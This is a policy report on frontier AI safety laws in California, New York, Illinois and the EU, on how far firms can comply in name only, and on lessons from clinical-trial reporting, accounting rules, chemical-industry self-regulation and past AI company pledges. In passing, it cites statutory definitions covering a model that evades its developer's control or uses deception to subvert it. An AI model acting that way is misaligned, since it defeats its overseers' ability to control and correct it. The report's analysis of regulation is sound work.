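# How well mandatory AI safety testing and disclosure rules work when firms can choose whether to comply

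## What the rules require and where compliance becomes a choice

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on companies, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union adopted such rules in 2024 as part of its AI Act. California and New York followed in 2025, and Illinois in 2026. Each law is a mandate, meaning that it imposes a legal duty to test, publish or report, whether or not anyone enforces it.

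The laws address rare, very large harms. The three states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

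Companies decide much of what these laws require of them. A developer writes its own safety plan, largely chooses its own tests and is the first to judge which mishaps count as incidents. How much such a law changes conduct depends a good deal on which decisions it leaves to the firm.

### The four laws side by side

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a comparison of the four regimes, which it updated on 28 July 2026. The exact wording of the American laws matters. SB 53's main duties are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, and its penalty is in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took its present form in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). SB 315 is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial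 Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Law | Whom it covers | What it requires | From when | Maximum penalty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most duties fall only on "large frontier developers", which also had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | A published frontier AI framework, and compliance with it; a transparency report at release; summaries of internal-use risk, normally every three months; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours where life is in danger; whistleblower protection | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | California Legislature; METR |
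| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, with exceptions in both directions | Model evaluation, risk mitigation, security and incident reports. The Code adds a framework, a model report to the EU's AI Office before release, and outside evaluators | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | METR; Article 101 of the AI Act for the fine |
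| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, with a more detailed framework, incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement filed with the state | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for failing to file | New York State Senate |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in California, with 72-hour incident reports, a filed disclosure statement and a yearly third-party audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | As in New York | Illinois General Assembly |

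In December 2026 only the Californian and European rules bind anyone. In late October, the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* still carried the note "Effective January 1, 2027". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) dates Illinois's filing and whistleblower rules to 2027 and its framework and audit requirements to 2028. The Illinois clause on transparency reports has no starting date, so it presumably applies from 2027, a year before the state requires the framework whose risk assessments the report must summarise. This gap matters less than it seems, because California's SB 53 already requires the same firms to have a framework. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state statutes together a de facto national standard, since developers offer the same models in every state.

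A provider may sign the EU's Code of Practice as one way to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Meta declined to sign and must show compliance by other adequate means. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

### Testing, publishing and keeping to one's own plan

Of the four laws, only the EU's directly requires firms to test their models. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The Code sets out what a serious evaluation needs, such as enough computing power, staff and access to the model. Neither text lists named tests with pass marks.

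The American laws require disclosure mainly through the transparency report, which a developer must publish when it releases a new frontier model. A large developer must summarise in its report the assessments of catastrophic risk that its own framework calls for, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

In its frontier AI framework, a developer states how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The state laws also require the developer to do what it promises there. A firm that skips outside testing of a model therefore breaks the law only if it promised that testing in its framework. METR reads the duties in SB 315 together as requiring some risk assessment after all, because a developer has to report on assessments that it must describe in its framework. That seems right, though the developer still decides how deep the assessment goes. Scholars call this design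 management-based regulation, in which the rule requires a firm to write and follow its own risk plan but does not fix the result.

None of the state laws lets an official block a release because the model is dangerous. New York and Illinois do forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers the firm's names, addresses, principal owners and contact persons. A developer can therefore meet this requirement even if its model is dangerous. The European Commission has more power under Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model and fine a provider that refuses. But the provider still doesn't need approval before release and may go to market once it has sent the AI Office its report.

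### How the United States came to rely on disclosure

The first American mandate was President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act to require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report to the Commerce Department on their training runs, how they protected the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and the results of their adversarial tests. The department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never completed it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

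California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by the risk of the settings in which people used them. SB 53 came a year later, and Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* describes it as a strategic shift away from the mandates that had drawn criticism.

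The new bill also became milder in the legislature. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that an early version required yearly independent audits from 2030 and a safety protocol describing the developer's testing procedures "in specific detail". The final text drops the audits and replaces the protocol with a framework describing how the developer "approaches" a list of topics. In the statement of intent, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature conceded that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". Newsom signed the law and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, offered it as a blueprint for other states.

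New York started with a stricter bill and moved towards the blueprint. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* records that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026. The amended act drops the ban on unsafe releases and cuts the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* presents the lower penalties as bringing the state closer to SB 53.

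Illinois, by contrast, has the first law in the country to require a yearly third-party audit of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. A third-party audit is a check of a firm's conduct or claims by an outside body. In Illinois it covers whether the firm followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. The bill met little resistance from lawmakers, with votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

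### Federal attempts to override the states

Federal law can override (pre-empt) state law, and the technology industry has sought a single national rule for AI. Congress has so far declined to pre-empt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The administration then acted on its own through Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. The White House followed with a legislative framework in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal law would override some state laws.

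None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) noted at the end of November. The administration would need a court ruling to displace SB 53 by these means. But pressure may work without one. Colorado replaced its broader AI Act with a weaker, notice-based law in May 2026, before any court had decided the suits xAI and the Justice Department brought against it.

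The serious proposals in Congress date from the summer of 2026. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported a bipartisan House draft in June. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Those areas make up most of what the three state laws cover. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a different version, which would keep a state law in force if it protects the public more than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may proceed without him in the new Congress, where Democrats will hold both chambers. *Panelists Debate Federal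 Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the country still had no comprehensive federal law as of 2 December.

### One model from training to release

Suppose a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue finishes training a model in early 2027 and wants to offer it in the United States and Europe.

The company has to count the computing operations used in training to work out whether the laws cover its model. The state definitions include operations from later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. They do not mention distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, so the company initially decides whether the large model's operations count towards the small model's total. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the developers that have filed statements, so the public can at least see if a developer is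 missing. The EU's AI Office can go further by bringing in a model below the threshold or exempting one above it. Revenue also affects what the company has to disclose. If its revenue was $499 million in the previous year, it could publish a report giving the release date, languages, intended uses and a few similar facts, with nothing on catastrophic risk.

California's statute lists ten topics that a company's framework must cover, including the capability thresholds at which a model could become catastrophic, the safeguards that follow, the security of the weights and the handling of incidents, but it sets no threshold or minimum safeguard. New York requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same topics, which should produce a longer document, though not necessarily a stricter one. One of the ten topics is how the company determines that it has modified a model enough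 to owe a new transparency report, so the company decides what triggers one of its own duties. It may also change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that has signed the Code of Practice sends its framework to the AI Office and has to explain in it how it decides that a risk is acceptable.

The company then chooses its tests. Under state law, the framework it wrote governs that choice. It must disclose how much outside evaluators took part, but it could apparently satisfy that requirement by reporting that none did. The Code is more demanding. It recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before release and calls for independent outside evaluation of each new frontier model. There is an exception for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, and the company initially makes that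 comparison itself.

The company may have been using the model internally for months by this point. Under the state laws, offering a model to third parties counts as deployment, but using it in-house does not. For internal use, the company must send the state a quarterly summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk, a phrase that leaves open how often the company must assess that risk. In California the company can switch to another reasonable schedule by giving written notice, whereas in New York the supervising office has to agree.

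Under SB 53, a company may publish its transparency report at the same time as it releases the model, so nobody outside the company need have read the report beforehand. The company can redact whatever it judges necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the character and justification of each redaction, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The section that allows redactions does not provide for an official to review them.

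Suppose an intruder copies the weights a month later and nobody is harmed. Under the state laws, a theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the company need not report this one on that ground. The Code gives a signatory five days to report the same theft to the AI Office as a serious cybersecurity breach. The states also require a report if a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The engineers who discover the episode have to decide whether it meets that description, and if they decide it does not, the state may never learn of it. All three states exempt the reports they do receive from public-records requests.

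### When a duty is voluntary in practice

A legal duty is voluntary in practice if a firm can expect to lose little by ignoring it or complying only superficially. The expected loss is roughly the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty, plus whatever the firm stands to lose in reputation, customers or staff. When firms comply to avoid this loss, the rule is working through deterrence.

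A company can ignore a duty with little risk when outsiders cannot see the omission. Anyone can check whether its website carries a framework, but outsiders will not learn that it skipped a promised test, or chose not to classify an incident as critical, unless an employee reports it or an auditor finds it. A company can also hollow out a duty openly by publishing a framework with vague thresholds, appointing an officer to look after it and carrying on as before. This is symbolic compliance, which means adopting the documents and offices that a rule calls for without changing the conduct it aims at. The state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements, but a vague statement is often not false, and the laws exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith.

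The maximum penalty is much larger in the EU than in California. For the company with $2 billion in revenue, California's ceiling is $1 million per violation, or 0.05% of annual revenue, while the EU's is about $60 million. Several violations in California could add up, but the penalty section does not explain how to count them. In the EU, a weak framework also goes to an office that can demand improvements, so writing one may have serious consequences there and almost none in California. This comparison does not cover how often any authority uses these powers.

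Whether firms comply is also a separate question from whether the law changed anything. Uptake is the share of covered firms that do what the mandate requires. The additional effect is how much the mandate changed what firms would otherwise have done. The gap between them could be large here, because the New York State Senate recorded, in the findings that open its amendment, that the major developers had already adopted and published frameworks voluntarily. Every covered firm might publish one in 2027 with little change in how any of them works. An additional effect would then have to come from the developers whose disclosures were inconsistent and insufficient according to the same findings, or from firms that would otherwise have dropped a voluntary practice.

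## How a mandate's effect depends on which firms take it up

Counting the firms that comply with a mandate is fairly easy. To work out how much the mandate reduced risk, one also has to know what each firm was doing before and how much of the danger comes from that firm. A simple formula puts these together:

Risk reduction = the sum, over all covered firms, of (the firm's share of total risk) × (1 if the rule changed the firm's conduct, otherwise 0) × (the proportional reduction in that firm's risk)

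The shares are based on risk just before the rule took effect, so if a firm had already become safer, the formula uses its lower risk.

Suppose ten firms carry equal risk, and doing what a rule requires halves a firm's risk. Six firms comply, but four of them were already doing what the rule requires. The rule therefore changes the behavior of only two firms, which hold 20% of the risk, and reduces total risk by 10%. Counting all six compliant firms would wrongly give a 30% reduction.

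Now suppose the four firms that don't comply account for 70% of the risk, and the two that newly comply account for only 10% combined. Uptake is still 60%, but the additional effect falls to 5%.

| Group | Cut in each firm's risk due to the rule | Share of risk, equal firms | Contribution | Share of risk, unequal firms | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four firms that already complied | 0 | 40% | 0 | 20% | 0 |
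| Two new compliers | 50% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Four hold-outs | 0 | 40% | 0 | 70% | 0 |

Each frontier AI developer's share of the total risk can only be guessed. It presumably rises with the capability of the developer's models, so a few leading firms would account for much of the total. Most of those firms had frameworks before the law, like the four early firms in the example. Compliance scores for AI developers measure uptake, and cannot show on their own whether the law made any developer do something new.

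### The average effect and the effect on firms that moved

In the equal version of the example, the average effect on all covered firms is 10%, and the effect on the two firms that follow the practice because of the rule is 50%. The second figure is the first divided by those two firms' share of all covered firms (10% ÷ 20% = 50%). Statisticians call the average the intention-to-treat effect and the effect on those two firms the complier average causal effect. "Complier" here means only a firm that follows the practice because of the rule, which excludes the four that would have followed it anyway.

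Researchers can't identify which firms changed their behavior because of a rule, since they can't observe what each firm would have done without it. They can estimate the share that changed by comparing covered firms with similar uncovered ones. If 60% of covered firms and 40% of uncovered firms follow a practice, the rule led an estimated 20% of firms to adopt it. If the covered firms' risk is also 10% lower, dividing 10% by 20% gives an estimated 50% reduction among the firms that changed. Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist set out the conditions for this calculation in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (1994).

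The calculation fails if the rule also affects firms whose compliance it left unchanged. Suppose one of the four early firms had gone well beyond the rule but now does only the legal minimum, raising its risk by half. The average effect drops by 5 percentage points to 5%, and the division gives 25%, although the two new compliers still halved their risk.

The fall in total risk should be divided by the share of risk held by the firms that moved, rather than by their share of the number of firms. In the unequal version of the example, those firms are 20% of all firms but hold 10% of the risk, and total risk falls by 5%. Dividing 5% by 10% gives the correct effect of 50%, while dividing by 20% gives 25%.

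For frontier AI, the harder problem is finding a comparison group. California's law applies to nearly all the leading developers, and the smaller firms that are exempt from most of its duties also tend to have smaller staffs and weaker models. Comparing the same firms before and after the law mixes its effect with the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime, such as pressure from customers. Comparing firms that comply with firms that don't is even less reliable because of selection, since whatever leads a firm to comply may also affect its risk.

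Even a sound estimate of a rule's effect applies only to the firms that complied because of the rule. A mild rule probably brings in the firms that can comply easily. In the unequal example, a tougher rule that brought in the four hold-outs would cut total risk by another 35 percentage points if compliance halved their risk too. But the hold-outs may comply grudgingly or face different hazards, so the 50% reduction measured at the other two firms may not apply to them.

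### Reporting the results of clinical trials

Uptake of a disclosure rule has been measured unusually well in medicine. Under the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, the sponsor of a trial (the company, university or agency responsible for it) must post the results of certain trials on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last participant's final check for the trial's main outcome. As with AI transparency reports, the organisation that ran the test has to publish a result it may not like. A rule in force since January 2017 clarified which trials the law covers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each trial with missing results.

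DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, used the whole registry to identify trials that were due to report results. Of 4,209 such trials in September 2019, sponsors had reported 1,722 (40.9%) on time and 63.8% when late reports are included. The on-time rate had been flat since July 2018, so sponsors did not seem to be getting used to the rule.

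Compliance varied widely with the kind of sponsor. After adjusting for other features of the trials, DeVito and colleagues found that companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time as universities and other non-government sponsors. The quarter of sponsors with the most registered trials had nearly twelve times the odds of the quarter with the fewest. Odds are the chance of complying divided by the chance of not complying, so this does not mean twelve times the rate. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest rate of on-time reporting, at 31.4%.

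George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, wrote that large companies usually have regulatory affairs departments to handle disclosure, and that academic medical centres often do worse at it (*FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*). If such departments explain the difference, large frontier developers should comply with a simple duty to publish more often than trial sponsors generally do, since they all have the revenue to pay for one.

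It is harder to say how much of the reporting the law caused. An earlier study, which Anderson and colleagues published in 2015, found that sponsors reported 13.4% of trials within a year. The difference between that figure and 40.9% is weak evidence of a large gain from the 2017 rule, because the earlier study included trials that the law did not cover. The National Institutes of Health, which fund much American medical research, told RAPS's *Trial Transparency* that the increase was "likely due to the Final Rule". Tidmarsh, who co-authored a before-and-after study, also reported improvement, mainly in trials that the institutes funded. Neither comparison rules out other influences, such as pressure from campaigners and journals.

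The timing of reports is better evidence. DeVito and colleagues found that submissions rose steeply as the one-year deadline approached, especially from companies. Sponsors had little reason except the law to hurry then, so the deadline must have changed when some of them reported. It is unclear whether those sponsors would otherwise have reported later or never. Once a trial was overdue, companies were less likely than other sponsors to report it at all, which suggests that the companies still holding out were not just slow.

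The latest figures on missing trial results differ because the authorities and outside researchers count differently. The FDA announced in April 2026 that 29.6% of the trials that were very likely covered by the reporting rule and past their deadline had no results on the registry. TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial reporting, says in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial results* that an independent tracker puts the missing share at 21.5%. Neither figure counts a late report as a failure. Both are lower than the 36% missing in 2019, but some of that fall can be explained without any change in sponsors' conduct, since they have had years longer to post their oldest results.

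Even the number of covered trials is uncertain, because the FDA has to search each trial's confidential files to tell whether the law applies. New York City's law on hiring algorithms has a similar problem because outsiders often cannot tell which employers it covers.

A missing trial also matters more if its result was bad. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold (2026), two lawyers who advise on such cases, replied in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* that in their experience most failures to report come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who is responsible. This dispute is about the hold-outs' share of the risk in the formula. The missing 20% or 30% of trials hold about that share of the useful information if sponsors forget at random, and more if they hide bad results.

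A single sponsor's failure to disclose results can matter a great deal. Before the law, SmithKline Beecham concealed results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine did not help adolescents and increased suicidal thoughts, according to *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, an Undark article reprinted by The Good Men Project.

The FDA has rarely used its enforcement powers. By April 2026 it had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2021, according to Wicks and Clissold. As of July, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of formal notices listed no fine against any of the eight recipients. In October the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*). The fines could in theory have exceeded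 $120 billion, according to an estimate that The Good Men Project attributes to DeVito's tracker.

Sponsors that heard from the regulator tended to respond quickly. Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021), in *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, studied 58 preliminary notices. The median sponsor posted its results three weeks after receiving one, according to CenterWatch's *FDA Should Get Far More Aggressive About Clinical Trial Reporting, Study Says*. Because these sponsors had been silent for a year or more, the notices probably prompted them to post. The quick response also suggests that many of them could have complied easily all along. However, the FDA chose which sponsors to notify, so the others might have been less responsive.

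The FDA's own inspections show how selection can make compliance look better than it is. In a February 2024 letter, the agency reported that more than 430 inspections of sponsors and investigators since 2017 had found few failures to follow the registry rules. Compliance looks much worse across the registry as a whole. Inspectors presumably visit organisations that are still running trials and have other business with the regulator, and some organisations fix violations once an inspector raises them. An AI regulator that looked mainly at firms already in contact with it could similarly overestimate compliance.

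In the same letter, the FDA called preliminary notices very effective but declined campaigners' request to send at least 250 a year, explaining that staff would have to check each case by hand and had other compliance work to do. On 30 March 2026 it tried a less labor-intensive approach, sending messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. TranspariMED reports that Christopher Morten, one of the campaigners, worried the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive". TranspariMED itself expected hundreds of missing results to appear and planned to check. But the FDA seems to have written to everyone on its list at once. If it had started with a randomly chosen half, comparing the two halves would have measured the additional effect directly.

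Evidence from Europe suggests that reminders may help. The European medicines regulator had no legal power to enforce reporting, but it emailed investigators about missing trial results. Reporting rates then rose substantially, with the largest increases in countries whose national regulators also sent reminders, according to the Sensible Medicine opinion article *The FDA has an invisible clinical trials problem*. This difference between countries makes it more plausible that the reminders had an effect, though the regulators that sent them may also have been more active in other ways.

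### International accounting standards

Low uptake limits a mandate's effect, but a mandate can also have little effect when most firms comply. From 2005 the European Union required listed companies to prepare their consolidated accounts under International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), a common set of accounting rules. Australia and several other countries did the same at about that time. Auditors and stock exchanges could easily see which standards a company used, so nearly every covered company switched.

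Researchers then looked at stock markets, particularly liquidity, which is how easily investors can trade a share without moving its price. Better accounts should raise liquidity because a buyer has less reason to fear that the seller knows something damaging.

In *Mandatory IFRS Reporting around the World* (2008), Holger Daske, Luzi Hail, Christian Leuz and Rodrigo Verdi studied more than 3,100 companies required to adopt International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) in 26 countries. They compared changes at these companies with changes in countries that had not adopted the standards. Liquidity rose by roughly 3% to 6% on average. The benefits appeared only in countries where companies had incentives to be transparent and legal enforcement was strong. Elsewhere, companies switched as required, but investors seem to have gained little.

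Even that average gain may not be due to the mandate. The market effects when the standards became mandatory were largest for companies that had adopted them voluntarily years before, even though the mandate did not change which standards those companies used. They correspond to the four early firms in the example, whose contribution should have been zero. They may have benefited because investors could now compare them with more companies, or because governments were improving enforcement at the same time. Either way, dividing the average effect by the share of companies that switched would misstate the effect on the companies that switched.

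In *Adopting a Label* (2013), the same four researchers studied differences between companies that adopted the standards. They suspected that some companies adopted them in name and changed very little, while others did so as part of a real effort to be more open. To separate the two groups, they looked at changes in each company's incentives to report well, its actual reporting (for instance, how its reported earnings related to its cash flow) and the number of analysts following it. They classed companies with larger improvements as "serious" adopters and the rest as "label" adopters. Liquidity rose and the cost of capital fell around serious adoptions, but not around label adoptions. The pattern was similar for voluntary and mandatory adopters.

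The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the classification. A company that is growing and seeking foreign investors may become a serious adopter and also see its shares trade more easily, even if the accounting standards contribute little to either. The study is therefore convincing evidence that companies under the same label behaved differently, but weaker evidence of how the standards affected the serious adopters.

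In *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement* (2013), Hans Christensen, Hail and Leuz tried to separate the effect of the standards from that of enforcement. They used differences in timing, since companies adopted the standards at different points in the year, depending on when their financial years ended, and countries tightened enforcement on separate dates. The gains in liquidity came almost entirely from five countries that had substantially strengthened enforcement at around the same time: Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. Germany, for example, set up a panel in 2005 to review companies' accounts. Countries that adopted the standards without strengthening enforcement saw little gain in liquidity, even if their legal systems were already strong.

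Liquidity rose by a similar amount for companies that faced the new enforcement but did not switch standards at that time. This is the study's most telling evidence that enforcement, or something that came with it, explains the rise better than the standards themselves. Mary Barth and Doron Israeli, discussing the study in print, still saw room for the standards to help when combined with stronger enforcement. The five countries also chose to strengthen enforcement, and they may have been improving their markets in other ways. Still, the evidence is strong against expecting much from near-universal uptake alone.

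### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Selection affected how seriously companies complied with the accounting standards, and in a voluntary programme it also affects which companies take part. The American chemical industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to commit to principles and codes of practice on pollution, safety and dealings with the public. During the 1990s the association did not require outside checks and expelled nobody for breaking the codes, so a company could join and enjoy the better reputation while changing little.

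Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used data from 1987 to 1996 in the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal record of the toxic chemicals that factories release. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same industry.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the programme. A simple comparison of members with non-members would therefore have made it look harmful even if it had no effect. King and Lenox also compared rates of improvement and found that members were reducing their emissions more slowly than non-members. They concluded that companies had taken advantage of the programme's lack of penalties. Comparing changes over time removes fixed differences between the groups, but the companies that joined may have been improving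 more slowly before they did.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger addressed this problem in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) by comparing members' plants with statistically similar plants owned by non-members from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, while pollution across all the plants fell by about 4% a year. Correcting better for selection therefore did not make the programme look more effective. Unmeasured differences between companies could still have affected the result, so the size of the increase is less certain than the finding that membership did not reduce pollution.

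In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two researchers estimated that the programme prevented about three accidents a year for every hundred plants, a reduction of roughly 70%. The programme apparently worked on accidents after failing on pollution, even though it had the same members and the same lack of sanctions. Companies probably had their own reasons to use the safety advice, because an accident destroys their equipment and injures their workers, while neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution.

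An AI catastrophe could ruin the developer that caused it, which gives the developer a reason to take precautions, but people outside the company would suffer most of the harm.

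## What AI developers did under pledges and then under law

For more than two years before SB 53 took effect, American AI developers' main safety obligations were promises they had made to governments. Their record under those promises is the closest thing to a baseline for judging what the laws added.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have internal and external testers attack their models, protect model weights, share information about risks with governments and one another, reward outsiders who found flaws, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. They said they intended to keep these promises until regulations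 on the same issues came into force.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, worded from the original text of the commitments. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers scored each company independently and agreed on about three quarters of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments. For example, the companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams without explaining what that meant.

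The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of 30 points), and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI safety, had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the gap, since both groups had more than fifteen months to publish something. They suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, selection worked in the opposite direction from Responsible Care, which heavier polluters were more likely to join.

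Companies scored best, at 92%, on marking audio and images as AI-generated. Many earned these points only because they make no audio or image models, but the eight companies that do make them still averaged 84%. Every company also reported its models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces.

Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The study also gives an average of 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies fit 17%.) Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

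A zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. The companies promised to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting, and they have good reasons to keep security details private. A point can also be weak evidence that a company kept its promise. Meta received one for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. Because nobody scored the companies on these indicators before July 2023, the results measure how much they disclosed under the pledge, but not how much difference the pledge made.

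### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The pledge that most resembled SB 53 came in May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and four more signed later. Each framework would state the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point.

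Twelve companies had published frameworks when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed them, equivalent to 60% of the pledge's twenty signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) had frameworks before they signed, so the pledge can have led to at most nine new ones. Meta, Microsoft and several others published theirs in early February 2025, as the deadline arrived. As with the sponsors of clinical trials, the timing suggests that the deadline affected their behaviour, though in this case no regulator enforced it.

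Mistral, the leading French developer, and the Chinese company Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) both signed the pledge in Seoul. More than two years later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) was still recommending that each publish a full framework.

### What the frameworks promised

It is easy to verify that a firm has published a framework, but the framework may commit the firm to very little. Stelling and her colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Their paper appeared in December 2025, so it describes the frameworks as they stood just before SB 53 took effect.

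Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" by combining the best score any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all its rivals' best practices would score 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
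| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |

Most companies scored near zero on looking for previously unidentified risks. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Seven described no internal audit, and only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail. The gap between the median and the peer ceiling is widest for governance, perhaps because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries without waiting for new research.

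Stelling and colleagues scored whether commitments were present, not how good they were or whether companies kept them, so a company that tests thoroughly but writes briefly would score badly. Their criteria are also demanding, and they accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. However, the low scores matter more once SB 53 applies, because there is less to enforce when a company commits to little in its framework.

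### Two indexes of company conduct

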